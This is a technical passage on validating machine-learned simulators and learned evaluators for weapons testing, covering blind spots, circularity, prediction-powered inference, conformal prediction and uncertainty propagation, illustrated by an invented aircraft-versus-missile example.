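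Bloomfield and colleagues tested a self-driving golf cart in a virtual environment and then on rollers in a laboratory, with printed panels in front of it to represent other road users. Three problems appeared only in the laboratory. The cart rarely detected the vehicle ahead, after a single braking signal it could not speed up again until it had stopped completely, and it failed to detect obstacles in the camera's blind spot. The laboratory setup partly caused the first problem, because the picture of a car had a wide white border and the recognition network often labelled the whole panel a bed.

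A disagreement between two test environments identifies a case to investigate but does not show which one is wrong. Agreement is even weaker evidence, since both may omit the same thing. If two contractors rely on the same intelligence estimate of a missile's range, their simulators will agree on that range no matter how wrong the estimate is.

### Flying where both may be wrong

Only live tests can reveal a difficulty that every simulator omits. Validators fly a mission, recreate its conditions in the simulator and compare the outcomes. If the flights are a random sample of missions, the results estimate the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces. The estimate requires many flights because only the failures count toward it. At a real failure rate of 10%, 100 flights would produce about ten failures. A simulator whose errors are independent of the system's would reproduce nine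 of them on average, and one whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the system's would reproduce four or five.

Few programmes can afford 100 flights, so they should use some of the flights they have to test suspected blind spots. In the constructed example, 5.5% of missions end in a hidden failure, so 20 random flights would have a 32% chance of encountering none (0.945²⁰). Suppose the ancestry list shows that neither the generator nor the recognition network had thin cloud in its training data, and suppose 40% of missions in thin cloud end in a hidden failure. Five flights in thin cloud would then have only an 8% chance of encountering none (0.6⁵).

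Targeted flights reveal only problems that somebody already suspected, and their failure rate does not apply to missions in general. If two of the five flights fail, the air force cannot conclude that the aircraft fails 40% of the time in war. Five flights are also too few to establish how often it fails in thin cloud.

Two failures in cases the simulator had shown as successes would still be enough to confirm the blind spot. The developers of both networks will then want recordings of thin cloud. If both teams receive the same recordings, from one place and one week, the networks may both improve on that kind of cloud but keep making the same errors on every other kind. The validators should divide new recordings between the teams by site and season, and withhold some from both teams.

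## When machine learning is used to validate machine learning

Recordings that validators withhold from both teams are useful only if somebody compares them with the simulator's output. People can watch 20 generated videos but not 20,000, so developers increasingly use another network for the comparison. This may be a motion estimator, which estimates camera movement from video, or a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images. But somebody then has to validate this learned evaluator too, and a sceptic may object that the argument is circular.

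### The circularity charge

As premises and a conclusion, the objection runs:

1. The air force trusts the aircraft because it succeeded in the simulator.
2. It trusts the simulator because a learned evaluator judged the simulator's output realistic.
3. It trusts the evaluator only because its judgments agree with the simulator and the aircraft's own software.
4. Claims that support only one another give no reason to believe any of them.
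5. The simulated successes therefore give no reason to believe that the aircraft works.

The fourth premise is slightly too strong, because agreement is some evidence that a simulator is good if a bad one would have been less likely to produce it. Suppose an evaluator accepts 95% of good simulators and 90% of bad ones. Its approval raises even odds that the simulator is good to only 1.06 to 1 (0.95/0.90). If it accepted only 20% of bad simulators, its approval would raise them to 4.75 to 1 (0.95/0.20). Shared training data tends to push an evaluator towards the first case, where its approval is very weak evidence.

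Developers can do more about the third premise. It stops being true once they check the evaluator against something outside the circle.

### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins described a similar problem in laboratory science in 1985 and called it the experimenters' regress. His best-known case was the early search for gravitational waves. Physicists could not tell whether a detector worked without knowing whether there were waves for it to detect, and they needed a working detector to find that out. The regress arises when the only sign that an instrument works is that it gives the expected result.

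To check whether their gravitational-wave detectors worked, physicists calibrated them with pulses of known strength. Joseph Weber, who claimed to have found gravitational waves, replied that real waves might not resemble the pulses. Calibration always assumes that the test signal is similar enough to the real one. Developers of learned evaluators make the same assumption in reverse, since they calibrate on real video and then measure artificial video.

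Philosophers disagree about how far simulation differs from other scientific methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* describes decades of debate over whether simulations are more like models or experiments, and a recent proposal to treat them as instruments. Frigg and Reiss's *The Philosophy of Simulation* challenges the claim that simulation raises new philosophical problems. If that challenge is right, calibration and independent checks, the usual defences against the regress, should work for simulators too. Sherrilyn Roush argues that experiment is epistemically superior to simulation, which implies that a simulator cannot fully replace live tests. An accreditor can accept both arguments, because both support checking the simulator against external measurements.

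Using one learned model to validate another is not circular if the validating model has been checked, directly or through other models, against a measurement that could have shown it to be wrong. Suppose validators trust a motion estimator because the paths it computed from video of 1,000 drives matched satellite navigation positions recorded in the car. Those positions do not depend on the estimator or the simulator, and an inaccurate estimator's paths would not have matched them. The match is therefore good evidence that the estimator is accurate, but only on video like that of the 1,000 drives.

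### The estimator behind the driving-model results

Oefinger and colleagues relied on such an estimator to compare the driving models Vista and Epona. Arai, Ishihara and colleagues (2024) trained it in *ACT-Bench* on four-second clips from nuScenes, using the car's recorded positions, along with manoeuvre labels derived from those positions by written rules.

Oefinger and colleagues tested the estimator on real clips before using it on generated video. Its paths were an average of 0.77 metres from the recorded ones, and its manoeuvre labels matched those of the written rules on 93.4% of the clips that the rules labelled. The objection that the validation is circular therefore fails here, because the estimator was checked against recorded positions. The researchers also rescored Vista's published videos and reproduced the published result, which confirmed that they were using the estimator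 as its developers had, but not that it was accurate.

According to the paper, differences close to 0.77 metres are not meaningful. On average, Vista was 2.2 metres farther from the commanded path than Epona. That difference is nearly three times 0.77 metres, so the ranking is probably right if the estimator is about as accurate on generated video as on real video.

The estimator's original validation has some weaknesses. Arai and colleagues picked 8,407 validation clips at random from the same collection as the training clips. Scenes in nuScenes last 20 seconds, so some validation clips may have come from the same scene as a training clip. The estimator's average error was 0.81 metres, much lower than the 7.52 metres of the baseline, DROID-SLAM. But for stationary cars, the estimator's error was 0.76 metres and DROID-SLAM's was only 0.06. Vista, one of the models the estimator scored, was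 also trained on nuScenes, so the two might share errors.

### Whether accuracy on real clips carries over

The evidence so far suggests that validators should not assume a learned estimator is as accurate on generated data as on real data. Apon, Hasan and Rahman (2026), in *Was the Model Given the Right Action?*, used a learned estimator to measure a robot's movement in real and generated video. For steps of about a metre, its forward-motion error was 0.35 metres larger on generated frames than on real ones. Either the generated scene moved by the wrong amount or the estimator misread it. To test whether visual flaws from the world model's image decoder were misleading the estimator, they passed real frames through the decoder, which should add those flaws while preserving the true motion. This added only 0.008 metres of error. They could not determine how much of the remaining error came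 from the world model and how much from the estimator, which had also failed their own check of forward motion on real frames.

Another method, which matches visual features between frames and calculates the motion by geometry, succeeded for 83% of real pairs of frames but only 12% to 17% of generated ones. A likely reason, given in *WorldMark* (2026), is that methods for recovering camera position assume a rigid scene, which a failing generative model does not produce. An evaluator may therefore be least reliable when the simulator performs worst.

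Test software can introduce its own errors. Apon and colleagues found that the published test code for one world model encoded the robot's actions differently from its training code. Correcting the inputs, without retraining, reduced the average visual error by 42% and changed which version of the model ranked best. Oefinger and colleagues had to write an adapter to give Epona its commands. They checked the adapter on real paths, where its headings were within 0.4 degrees of the recorded ones on average.

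Evaluators that judge success need a different check. *OSCAR* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5 on 100 real robot clips, half of them successes. GPT-5 recognised 66% of the successes and 90% of the failures. If a fraction *s* of videos show success, a judge with those rates will report

*r* = 0.66*s* + 0.10(1 − *s*).

When 80% of videos show success, the judge reports only 55%. Analysts can estimate the true success rate *s* from the reported rate *r* as (*r* − 0.10)/0.56, but this correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on generated video. If the judge accepted 25% of generated failures instead of 10%, and half the videos showed success, it would report 45.5%, which the correction would turn into 63%.

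Agreement between judge models does not show that they are right. In *The Flip Test* (2026), two versions of Google's Gemini classified the outcomes of 6,600 generated videos, such as which way a seesaw tipped, and gave the same answer for 85.8% of them. On 600 videos that people had labelled, one of the two matched the human label 79% of the time. Training a model specifically for judging may not make it a better judge either. *FailBench* (2026) tested judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources, and every model trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest.

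Even a perfect judge will give the wrong result if the generated video shows the wrong outcome. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldOracle*, show a robot failing to grasp a piece of fruit while a world model, given the same actions, shows it succeeding. A perfect judge would correctly label that video a success. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) therefore reports separate tests of whether the judge correctly labels what each video shows and whether the world model and judge together reproduce the reference success rates. Validators can do the first test by having people label a random sample of generated clips, but the second requires real outcomes.

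### Correcting a simulator with live trials

A small number of live trials can correct a simulator of unknown quality, provided that validators choose the trials at random. Let *X* be the conditions of a mission, *Y* the live result (1 for success and 0 for failure) and *f* the simulated result under the same conditions. The true success rate is

E[*Y*] = E[*f*] + E[*Y* − *f*].

This holds for any simulator, because the two *f* terms cancel. Validators can estimate E[*f*] from a large number *N* of simulated missions, and E[*Y* − *f*] from *n* missions that they both fly and simulate. The estimate is the simulated mean plus the average difference between live and paired simulated results:

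*μ̂* = (1/*N*) Σⱼ *f*ⱼ + (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*Y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ).

A simulator that reported success every time would contribute 1 to the first term and −1 to the second, leaving the average of the live results. The method avoids the circularity because it assumes nothing about the simulator's quality. It also corrects for the errors of a learned judge that scores the simulated missions, because those errors are part of *f*. But the live results must come from some other source.

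If the paired missions are separate from the *N* simulated ones, the squared standard error is

Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*Y* − *f*)/*n*.

More simulation reduces only the first term. The paired correction helps only if this total is less than Var(*Y*)/*n*, the variance of the estimate from live trials alone. With plenty of simulation, the differences must vary less than the live results do.

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. It assumes that the simulated and flown missions are drawn independently from the missions in the intended use. If range safety rules out difficult missions, the estimate applies only to missions the air force could have flown. Validators must recreate the flown missions in the simulator in the same way as the others, using the same software version throughout. Developers also cannot tune the simulator on the paired flights first, for the same reason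 they cannot validate a network on its training data.

### Uses in robot and vehicle testing

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a robot arm that picked up and placed objects. The team scored 60 objects in both reality and simulation, and as many as 700 more in simulation alone. The paired scores had an average correlation of 0.72. The 90% confidence interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16 of the full scale, and the method needed over 25% fewer real trials to reach that width than real testing alone would have.

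In another experiment with a different control policy, the correlation was about −0.05, and the method gave no benefit. The researchers also repeated each paired simulation from slightly different starting positions and averaged the results, which makes the simulated score less dependent on luck. Military validators could do the same with few extra resources. However, the additional simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones, so the requirement that both come from the same range of conditions held only approximately.

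For vehicles, *Sim2Val* (2025) uses a related technique called control variates, which weights the simulated results by how closely they track the real ones. With 138 real driving episodes at intersections and their reconstructions in a neural simulator, it estimated the closest distance to another vehicle as precisely as 807 real episodes alone would have. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995, much higher than a combat simulator is likely to achieve, since this simulator reconstructed the same drives it was compared with. Badithela and colleagues also warn that, with few samples, intervals from control variates may contain the true value less often than they should.

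Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, take a similar approach to delicate robot tasks, using a limited number of paired real runs to calibrate estimates from simulation. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) proposes a method that does not need paired trials. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, extend this method to intervals that remain valid however often testers look at the results. That would suit a flight programme, where managers want to see the score after every flight and may be tempted to stop testing when the results look good.

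### Twenty paired flights in the constructed example

All the results in this example are invented. The constructed aircraft succeeded in 900 of 1,000 simulated missions, a rate of 0.90. The air force now draws 20 more missions at random from the same range, flies them with friendly pilots playing the enemy, and recreates each one in the simulator. The aircraft succeeds in 15 of the live missions and 18 of the simulated ones. The outcomes differ for three missions, all of which succeeded in the simulator but failed live.

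The average difference is −3/20, or −0.15, so the corrected estimate is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. The sample variance of the differences is 0.134, which gives a standard error of

√(0.09/1,000 + 0.134/20) ≈ 0.082.

The 20 live results alone also average 0.75, but with a standard error of 0.099. Matching the corrected estimate's standard error of 0.082 without simulation would take about 29 live flights. The two estimates agree only because the simulated success rate in the 20 paired missions happened to be 0.90, the same as in the 1,000. If the 20 missions had been unusually hard, with 16 simulated successes and 13 live ones, the live average would have fallen to 0.65, while the corrected estimate would have stayed at 0.75.

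The rough 95% interval is 0.75 ± 0.16, or 0.59 to 0.91. It includes the required 0.80, so the flights do not establish whether the aircraft meets its requirement. It also barely includes the simulator's original 0.90. If the rates stayed the same, excluding 0.80 would take about 230 paired flights, or about 290 live flights without simulation. Running unlimited simulated missions would reduce the 230 only to about 200. The interval is rough because a normal approximation is not very reliable with three disagreements.

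The improvement depends on which missions fail, as well as how many. In each row below, the aircraft succeeds in 15 live missions and 18 simulated ones.

| Live failures that the constructed simulator reproduced | Disagreements in 20 pairs | Corrected estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.082 |
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.110 |
| 0 of 5 | 7 | 0.75 | 0.132 |

The estimate is the same in all three rows, but in the last two, the air force would do better to use the live results alone, which have a standard error of 0.099. It should decide before the flights how it will choose between the two methods, since picking whichever interval looks better afterwards would make the result seem more certain than it is.

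A live flight can also reintroduce the circularity. Nobody fires real missiles at the aircraft during these missions, so a computer calculates whether each simulated shot would have hit. If it uses the simulator's neural fly-out model, any error in the missile's range affects the live and simulated results in the same way and cancels out of the difference between them. The corrected estimate would then seem well supported by live data but still contain all of that error. Scoring the live shots with the slower parent model would not be enough, because the network learned from it. Validators need an independently developed missile model, preferably one they have checked against the live firings. The same problem applies to the friendly pilots who play the enemy, so 0.75 estimates success against their imitation rather than against the real enemy.

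Recording a graded score for each flight, such as the smallest miss distance, provides more information than recording only success or failure. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, reports a case in which establishing a difference between policies took 80 pass-or-fail trials but only 18 trials with a continuous score. A graded score would not directly show whether the aircraft met its 80% requirement, but it could reveal much sooner that the simulator was overstating the aircraft's performance.

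### When no live trial is possible

Without live results, E[*Y* − *f*] is unknown, and neither more simulation nor agreement among learned evaluators can supply it. The simulator may still help choose between designs. According to *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026), an inaccurate model can rank policies correctly if its errors are similar for all of them. For example, if two versions of an aircraft would succeed in 70% and 60% of real missions, a simulator that adds 20 percentage points to both ranks them correctly. If it adds 5 points to the better version and 20 to the worse one, the order reverses. The paper's method uses simulation to decide which policies to compare but rejects a policy only on real outcomes, so a ranking from simulation alone remains provisional.

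Simulation can also uncover faults that engineers then confirm in other ways. If a sign error in the software turns the aircraft towards a missile, the error is real however inaccurate the missile model may be. Measurements of individual parts can rule out some errors, though they do not test how the parts behave together.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) distinguishes confidence in an estimate of physical performance from the maturity of the process that produced it. A programme with no live trials may have a mature process, with documented models and carefully tested evaluators, but this maturity does not provide a confidence interval for the real success rate. In the constructed example, the air force could say that the aircraft succeeds in 90% of missions if the missiles, sensor scenes and enemy pilots behave as modelled, but it could not say from measurements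 how far the real rate might be from 90%.

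## Carrying the simulator's uncertainty into the test result

Even without live trials, analysts can measure how much the simulated success rate changes under other plausible models of the missiles, sensor scenes and enemy pilots. They first estimate how wrong each learned model could be, then simulate whole missions using alternatives within that range of error.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

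*Aleatory uncertainty* is variation from chance, which remains however good the model is. Roy and Balch (2012), in *A Holistic Approach to Uncertainty Quantification with Application to Supersonic Nozzle Thrust*, give the example of a factory whose parts should be half a metre long. Measuring more parts reveals the spread in length but does not reduce it. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, which more data or better models could reduce. In the constructed missions, the weather varies by chance, while the typical burn time of the enemy missile's motor is a fixed number that the air force does not know.

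The Department of Defense manual instead distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which comes from random effects and shrinks as samples accumulate, from non-statistical, or systematic, uncertainty, which comes from unknown but constant errors. Validation reports must estimate both in numbers, if necessary with a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from educated guesses), and explain how much the uncertainty matters for the intended use.

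A systematic error such as a wrong burn time is epistemic, but statistical uncertainty is not quite the same as aleatory variation. More runs reduce the statistical uncertainty in the average, but no number of runs will make the next mission's outcome predictable.

### Ensembles, Gaussian processes and Bayesian networks

To build an *ensemble*, developers train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. If network *i* predicts a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ², the combined variance is

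σ² = (mean of the σᵢ²) + (variance of the μᵢ).

The first term estimates aleatory uncertainty and the second estimates epistemic uncertainty. The method assumes that the networks' predictions differ wherever they are wrong. But outside the training data, each ReLU network extrapolates linearly, and these extrapolations may be similar.

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over whole functions. Its kernel states how closely the outputs at two inputs should resemble each other. A common choice is

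*k*(*x*, *x*′) = *s*² *e*^(−(*x* − *x*′)²/2ℓ²),

where *s* sets the size of the variation and ℓ the distance over which it happens. After a single exact training run, the standard deviation at distance *d* from that run is

*s*√(1 − *e*^(−*d*²/ℓ²)),

which is 0.47*s* at half of ℓ, 0.80*s* at ℓ and 0.99*s* at twice ℓ. The uncertainty therefore grows away from the data, as it should. How fast it grows depends on *s* and ℓ, which developers fit to the existing data, and the function may change much faster elsewhere. Haman and Miller recommend Gaussian processes for simulators with continuous outputs and no random variation. Exact calculation becomes expensive, because its cost rises with the cube of the number of runs, so 100,000 launches cost a million times as much as 1,000.

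A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Developers choose a prior distribution *p*(*w*), update it with Bayes' rule,

*p*(*w* | data) ∝ *p*(data | *w*) *p*(*w*),

and predict with many networks sampled from the result. The method assumes a sensible prior, although the weights have no physical meaning that an expert could judge. The exact calculation is impractical for large networks, so developers use approximations. A cheap one, dropout, switches off random parts of the network at each prediction. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, note that it is often overconfident in regions absent from the training data.

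### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction makes no assumption about how the network works. To get intervals that contain the true miss distance 95% of the time, developers take four steps:

1. Hold back *n* launches from training, say 99. These are the calibration launches.
2. Calculate the network's absolute error on each.
3. Sort the errors and take the one in position ⌈0.95(*n* + 1)⌉, here the 95th smallest. Call it *q*.
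4. For every new launch, report the prediction plus or minus *q*.

If *q* is 3 metres, a prediction of 22 metres becomes an interval from 19 to 25. The guarantee assumes that the new launch comes from the same source as the other 99, so that shuffling all 100 would not change their joint probability, a property called exchangeability. The new launch's error is then equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than *q*.

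A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration launches, but the constructed programme has only four clean live firings. Using the largest of those four errors as *q* would guarantee 80% coverage (4/5), and that figure is an average over all the sets of four firings that might have taken place. For the four that did, there is a 5% chance that the true coverage is below 47%, which matches the 53% bound on the network's error rate calculated earlier. Calibrating on thousands of parent runs is easy, but the resulting interval is for the parent's answer, not the real missile's.

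*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives two main caveats about conformal prediction, which are that it needs exchangeable data and that its coverage is only an average. If a tenth of launches are hard, intervals that contain the truth for every easy launch but only half of the hard ones still average 95% coverage. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) notes that fixed-width intervals tend to be too narrow for hard cases and too wide for easy ones.

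The guarantee no longer holds when test conditions differ from those of the calibration launches, because the new error is not equally likely to take any rank among the calibration errors. Suppose the calibration errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, so that plus or minus 3 metres covers 95% of them. The aircraft then flies most of its missions near the limit of the missile's reach. If the standard deviation there is 3 metres, the same interval covers 68% of errors. If the standard deviation is still 1.5 metres but predictions are 3 metres too high on average, the interval covers 50%.

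### Repairs for changed conditions

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) describes a repair that weights each calibration case by

*w*(*x*) = *p*_test(*x*)/*p*_cal(*x*),

which compares how common its conditions are in the test and in the calibration data. If long-range launches are three times as common in the test, each one in the calibration set counts three times as much. Analysts must know this ratio or estimate it accurately. Heavy weights also use up data. If nine of the 99 launches count 30 times as much as the other 90, the set is worth about (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*² = 16 equally weighted launches. If the test includes conditions that the calibration data lack entirely, no weighting can help.

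*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the loss of coverage, which is small when conditions change only mildly. According to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025), these extensions no longer apply when the changes are large and unknown. An online version still guarantees average coverage over a stream of predictions, but it needs the true answer after each prediction, which isn't available in a simulated mission.

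### Twelve methods under increasing shift

Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven public engineering datasets, including ones on concrete strength, yacht hull resistance and the remaining life of jet engines. They tested each method on conditions like those in training, on a mild shift that overlapped the training data, and on a severe shift. In five datasets the severe shift was pure extrapolation, such as predicting the strength of concrete older than any training specimen. The target coverage was 95% for every method, and the table gives averages for six of the methods.

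| Method | Coverage, familiar conditions | Coverage, mild shift | Coverage, severe shift | Interval width under severe shift, as a share of the output's full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 56% |
| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 90% | 54% | 29% |
| Conformal, fixed width | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
| Conformal, scaled by a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |
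| Conformal, weighted | 96% | 95% | 88% of the cases it answered | 36% |

The Gaussian process methods had higher coverage partly because their intervals were very wide. On one dataset, the Gaussian process with the default kernel covered every severe-shift case, but its intervals were twice as wide as the output's full range, too wide to be useful. Choosing the kernel on the training data cut that coverage to 80%, and raised coverage from 8% to 48% on another dataset. This tuning improved results under mild shift, but the size of the improvement did not predict results under severe shift.

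The ensemble's intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger, but they were still too narrow. An ensemble may therefore be better at flagging doubtful launches than at supplying error bars for them. Under mild shift, its intervals covered 91% of cases overall but 81% in the worst subgroup, so the average also hid failures.

The weighted method returns no finite interval when its calibration data cannot support one. This happened in 85% of severe-shift cases on average, and in 98% of those in the five extrapolation datasets. The method still returned finite intervals for 3% of the concrete cases, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value. It also cannot detect a change in how inputs relate to outputs. If the enemy fits a new motor to the missile, the missile flies farther, but the weights do not change because launches look the same as before.

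Seven datasets are too few for a reliable ranking, and Lawal and colleagues found no significant difference between methods in overall interval quality. None of the datasets concerned weapons or combat. An accreditor still has good reason to ask for coverage measured under the conditions of intended use, since 96% coverage on held-out data was a poor guide to coverage under severe shift.

A simulator needs a rule for when the network refuses to predict a missile's path, because the mission cannot continue without that path. Analysts can let the mission continue with the network's best guess, mark it, and calculate the success rate twice, counting all marked missions first as successes and then as failures. If 100 of 1,000 constructed missions contain a refusal and 830 of the other 900 succeed, the success rate is between 83% and 93%, depending on how the marked missions would really have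 ended.

### Networks that agree because they share a parent

The spread of an ensemble of surrogates measures only the uncertainty in copying their parent. Suppose five networks learn from the same parent and predict maximum missile ranges of 37.9, 38.0, 38.0, 38.1 and 38.2 kilometres for one launch. Their standard deviation is 0.11 kilometres. If the parent's answer is 38 and the real missile reaches 40, their errors are about 17 times that standard deviation. Training 50 more networks on the same parent would only add more predictions near 38.

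In 2001, Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, introduced a way to include this kind of error. In the notation of *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022), their equation is

*y*(*x*) = η(*x*, φ) + δ(*x*) + ε.

Here *y* is the measurement, η is the model's output with physical parameters φ, and ε is measurement noise. The *model discrepancy* δ is the systematic difference that remains even with the best parameters. Kennedy and O'Hagan gave δ a Gaussian process prior and estimated it together with φ. Omitting δ can make the parameter estimates biased and overconfident.

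The data often cannot separate φ from δ. If the constructed missile flies 2 kilometres farther than its parent model predicts, the model's drag coefficient may be too high, or the model may omit something that would add 2 kilometres. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, report that the method can give unreasonable parameter values but is more robust when predicting the physical response. Validators should therefore be wary of treating a fitted drag coefficient as the missile's true one. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) suggests using several outputs or operating conditions to tell φ and δ apart. Here, engineers could fit the missile's speed at burnout as well as its range.

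For the constructed missile, the four long shots gave an average shortfall of 1.25 kilometres, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 2.8 kilometres. Analysts can run missions with several corrections from that interval, but they cannot then use the same shots to validate the corrected model.

### Running missions with each plausible version

Analysts carry these uncertainties into the result with two nested loops:

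1. Choose one plausible version of every uncertain component.
2. Keep those versions fixed and run *N* missions, with weather, starting positions and other chance events varying.
3. Record the fraction of missions that succeed.
4. Repeat with other sets of versions.
5. Report the range of the success rates.

If *e* stands for the chosen versions, *aⱼ* for the chance events in mission *j*, and *S* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, each pass through the outer loop estimates

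*P*(*e*) ≈ (1/*N*) Σⱼ *S*(*e*, *a*ⱼ).

Keeping *e* fixed matters because a real missile with a long burn time has that same burn time in every mission. If the software picks a new version for each mission, favourable and unfavourable errors average out, and the result looks far more certain than it is.

A related mistake is to treat an unknown quantity as if it were random. Suppose two unknown errors in missile range could each be anywhere from −1 to 1 kilometre. If analysts assume that every value is equally likely and that the errors are independent, they will calculate only a 1% chance that the total error exceeds 1.8 kilometres in either direction. That figure depends on their assumptions, because they knew only that the total was between −2 and 2 kilometres.

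*Advanced Model Recursions*, part of the manual for Sandia National Laboratories' Dakota software, describes two ways to interpret the results of the nested loops. If analysts know only intervals for the uncertain inputs, each resulting success rate is possible, but they cannot say which rates are more likely. If they can justify a probability distribution for those inputs, they can also report percentiles of the success rate, though these are only as credible as the distribution.

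This can take many runs. *Unified Framework for Hybrid Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation* (2025) describes a check with 201 values of one unknown and 10,000 samples for each, or about 2 million evaluations. Dakota can instead use optimisation to search for the highest and lowest rates, which may need fewer runs.

The order of the loops also affects the result. Roy and Balch recommend putting the unknown quantities in the outer loop if they are constants or independent of chance events. If they might depend on chance events in an unknown way, as the infrared generator's error might depend on the weather, analysts should reverse the loops and search all plausible versions within each random mission. This generally gives a wider range, because a different version may be worst in each mission.

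### Interactions and errors that grow

Varying one component at a time can miss the worst combinations. Suppose a slightly longer missile range alone lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points, and more convincing decoys alone lower it by 6. Together they might lower it by 16, because an aircraft that misses its target on the first pass has to turn back within reach of the missile. Five versions of each of the four learned components make 625 combinations, and running 2,000 missions for each combination would take 1.25 million missions. Analysts can instead run a well-spread sample of the combinations, then test more combinations near the worst ones.

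Some combinations of simulator settings and trained pilots make no sense. The constructed enemy pilots learned to shoot in a simulator where the missile had a certain range. If analysts give the missile a longer range without retraining the pilots, the pilots will still wait until they are closer to fire. The Department of Defense manual addresses a similar problem in simulations of several systems working together, where individually accredited models may rest on different assumptions and give wrong results in combination. It therefore requires the programme's modelling group to validate the connections between the models as well.

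Errors also accumulate within a flight. Suppose a network predicts the missile's position in 400 steps, and each step adds an error of about 0.1 metres. If the errors are independent and average zero, they typically add up to 0.1 × √400 = 2 metres. If the same error repeats at every step, the total is 40 metres, well beyond the warhead's lethal radius of 10 metres. Simulation software should therefore use the same ensemble member for the whole mission, because switching members at every step makes a constant error partly cancel.

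Conformal intervals that cover 95% of single steps are not guaranteed to cover 95% of whole flights. Developers can instead use the largest error along each calibration flight as its score, which gives a band that should contain 95% of complete paths if the flights are exchangeable. Calibrating on steps from flights that also supplied training data makes the intervals too narrow. When Lawal and colleagues calibrated on individual jet engine records instead of whole engines, coverage from fixed-width conformal prediction fell from 96% to 90% on new engines, and from 90% to 78% in the worst subgroup.

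### Five versions of the constructed missile network

In the constructed example, developers prepare five versions of the neural fly-out model. Versions A to D learned from the same parent, with different random starting weights. Version E learned from a parent whose motor burns for 9 seconds, the longest time the intelligence estimate allows, instead of 7.5. Analysts run 2,000 missions with each version and leave everything else unchanged. All the results are invented.

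| Version of the constructed network | Successes in 2,000 missions | Success rate | 95% interval from sampling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,940 | 0.97 | 0.963 to 0.977 |
| B | 1,900 | 0.95 | 0.940 to 0.960 |
| C | 1,840 | 0.92 | 0.908 to 0.932 |
| D | 1,800 | 0.90 | 0.887 to 0.913 |
| E | 1,520 | 0.76 | 0.741 to 0.779 |

Pooling the results gives 9,000 successes in 10,000 missions, a success rate of 0.90 plus or minus 0.006. The aircraft would still fall short of the required 0.80 if the real missile behaved like version E. Running more missions would reduce the sampling error but not the standard deviation between versions, which is 0.083, about 13 times the typical sampling error within one version.

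Developers chose which five versions to train rather than drawing them at random from a population of possible missiles, so four passes out of five do not mean that the aircraft has an 80% chance of meeting its requirement. They trained four copies of one parent and one copy of another. If they had trained three more copies of the long-burning parent, with the same result as E, half of the eight versions would fail and the average would drop to 0.85, although nobody would have learned anything new about the missile. The rate could also fall below the lowest one measured, because the enemy pilots in these runs had trained with the shorter-range missile and probably wasted some of E's extra reach. Specially trained opponents might use more of it.

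In the proceedings of the Canadian Nuclear Society, Jyrkama and Pandey argue that the uncertainty in an overall failure probability depends only on sampling error from the simulation, not on uncertainty in the inputs. This makes sense if engineers accept a probability for each input value, because averaging over those probabilities gives a single number. Here that would require a probability *w* that the real missile resembles E rather than A to D. With A to D weighted equally, the average success rate would be

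0.935(1 − *w*) + 0.76*w*,

which stays above 0.80 until *w* reaches 77%. But the air force will face one type of missile in every mission, so its long-run success rate would be near 0.76 or somewhere between 0.90 and 0.97. The probability of missing the requirement would be *w* itself, and no number of simulated missions can supply that.

The reported result should therefore be a range from 0.76 to 0.97 for the versions tried, with a note that the motor's burn time accounts for the low end. Paired live flights could correct the average success rate, but engineers can measure the burn time separately. They may already have the data, since radar tracks from the four long shots could show when each motor stopped. The parent's ranges were too short on average in those shots, which would fit a longer burn. If the tracks show a burn of about 7.5 seconds, version E is ruled out and the range narrows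 to between 0.90 and 0.97. If they show 9 seconds, versions A to D are ruled out, leaving only version E's estimate of 0.76, which is below the requirement.

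## Deciding what to accredit, for what use and within what limits

The accreditation authority has to sign a decision even though the constructed success rates range from 0.76 to 0.97, on both sides of the required 0.80. Its evidence is also mixed, including missile firings, image comparisons, exercise recordings and paired flights. Published scales can help grade such evidence, although most suit models that engineers wrote.

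### Scales for grading credibility

Under NASA's Standard 7009B (2024), assessors rate a model from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4 on five factors: data pedigree, verification, validation, technical review and development management. Six more factors cover the results of a particular study, including how well analysts have described the uncertainty. A model must meet all of a level's conditions to earn that level. NASA also advises against combining the factors, so good documentation cannot make up for weak validation.

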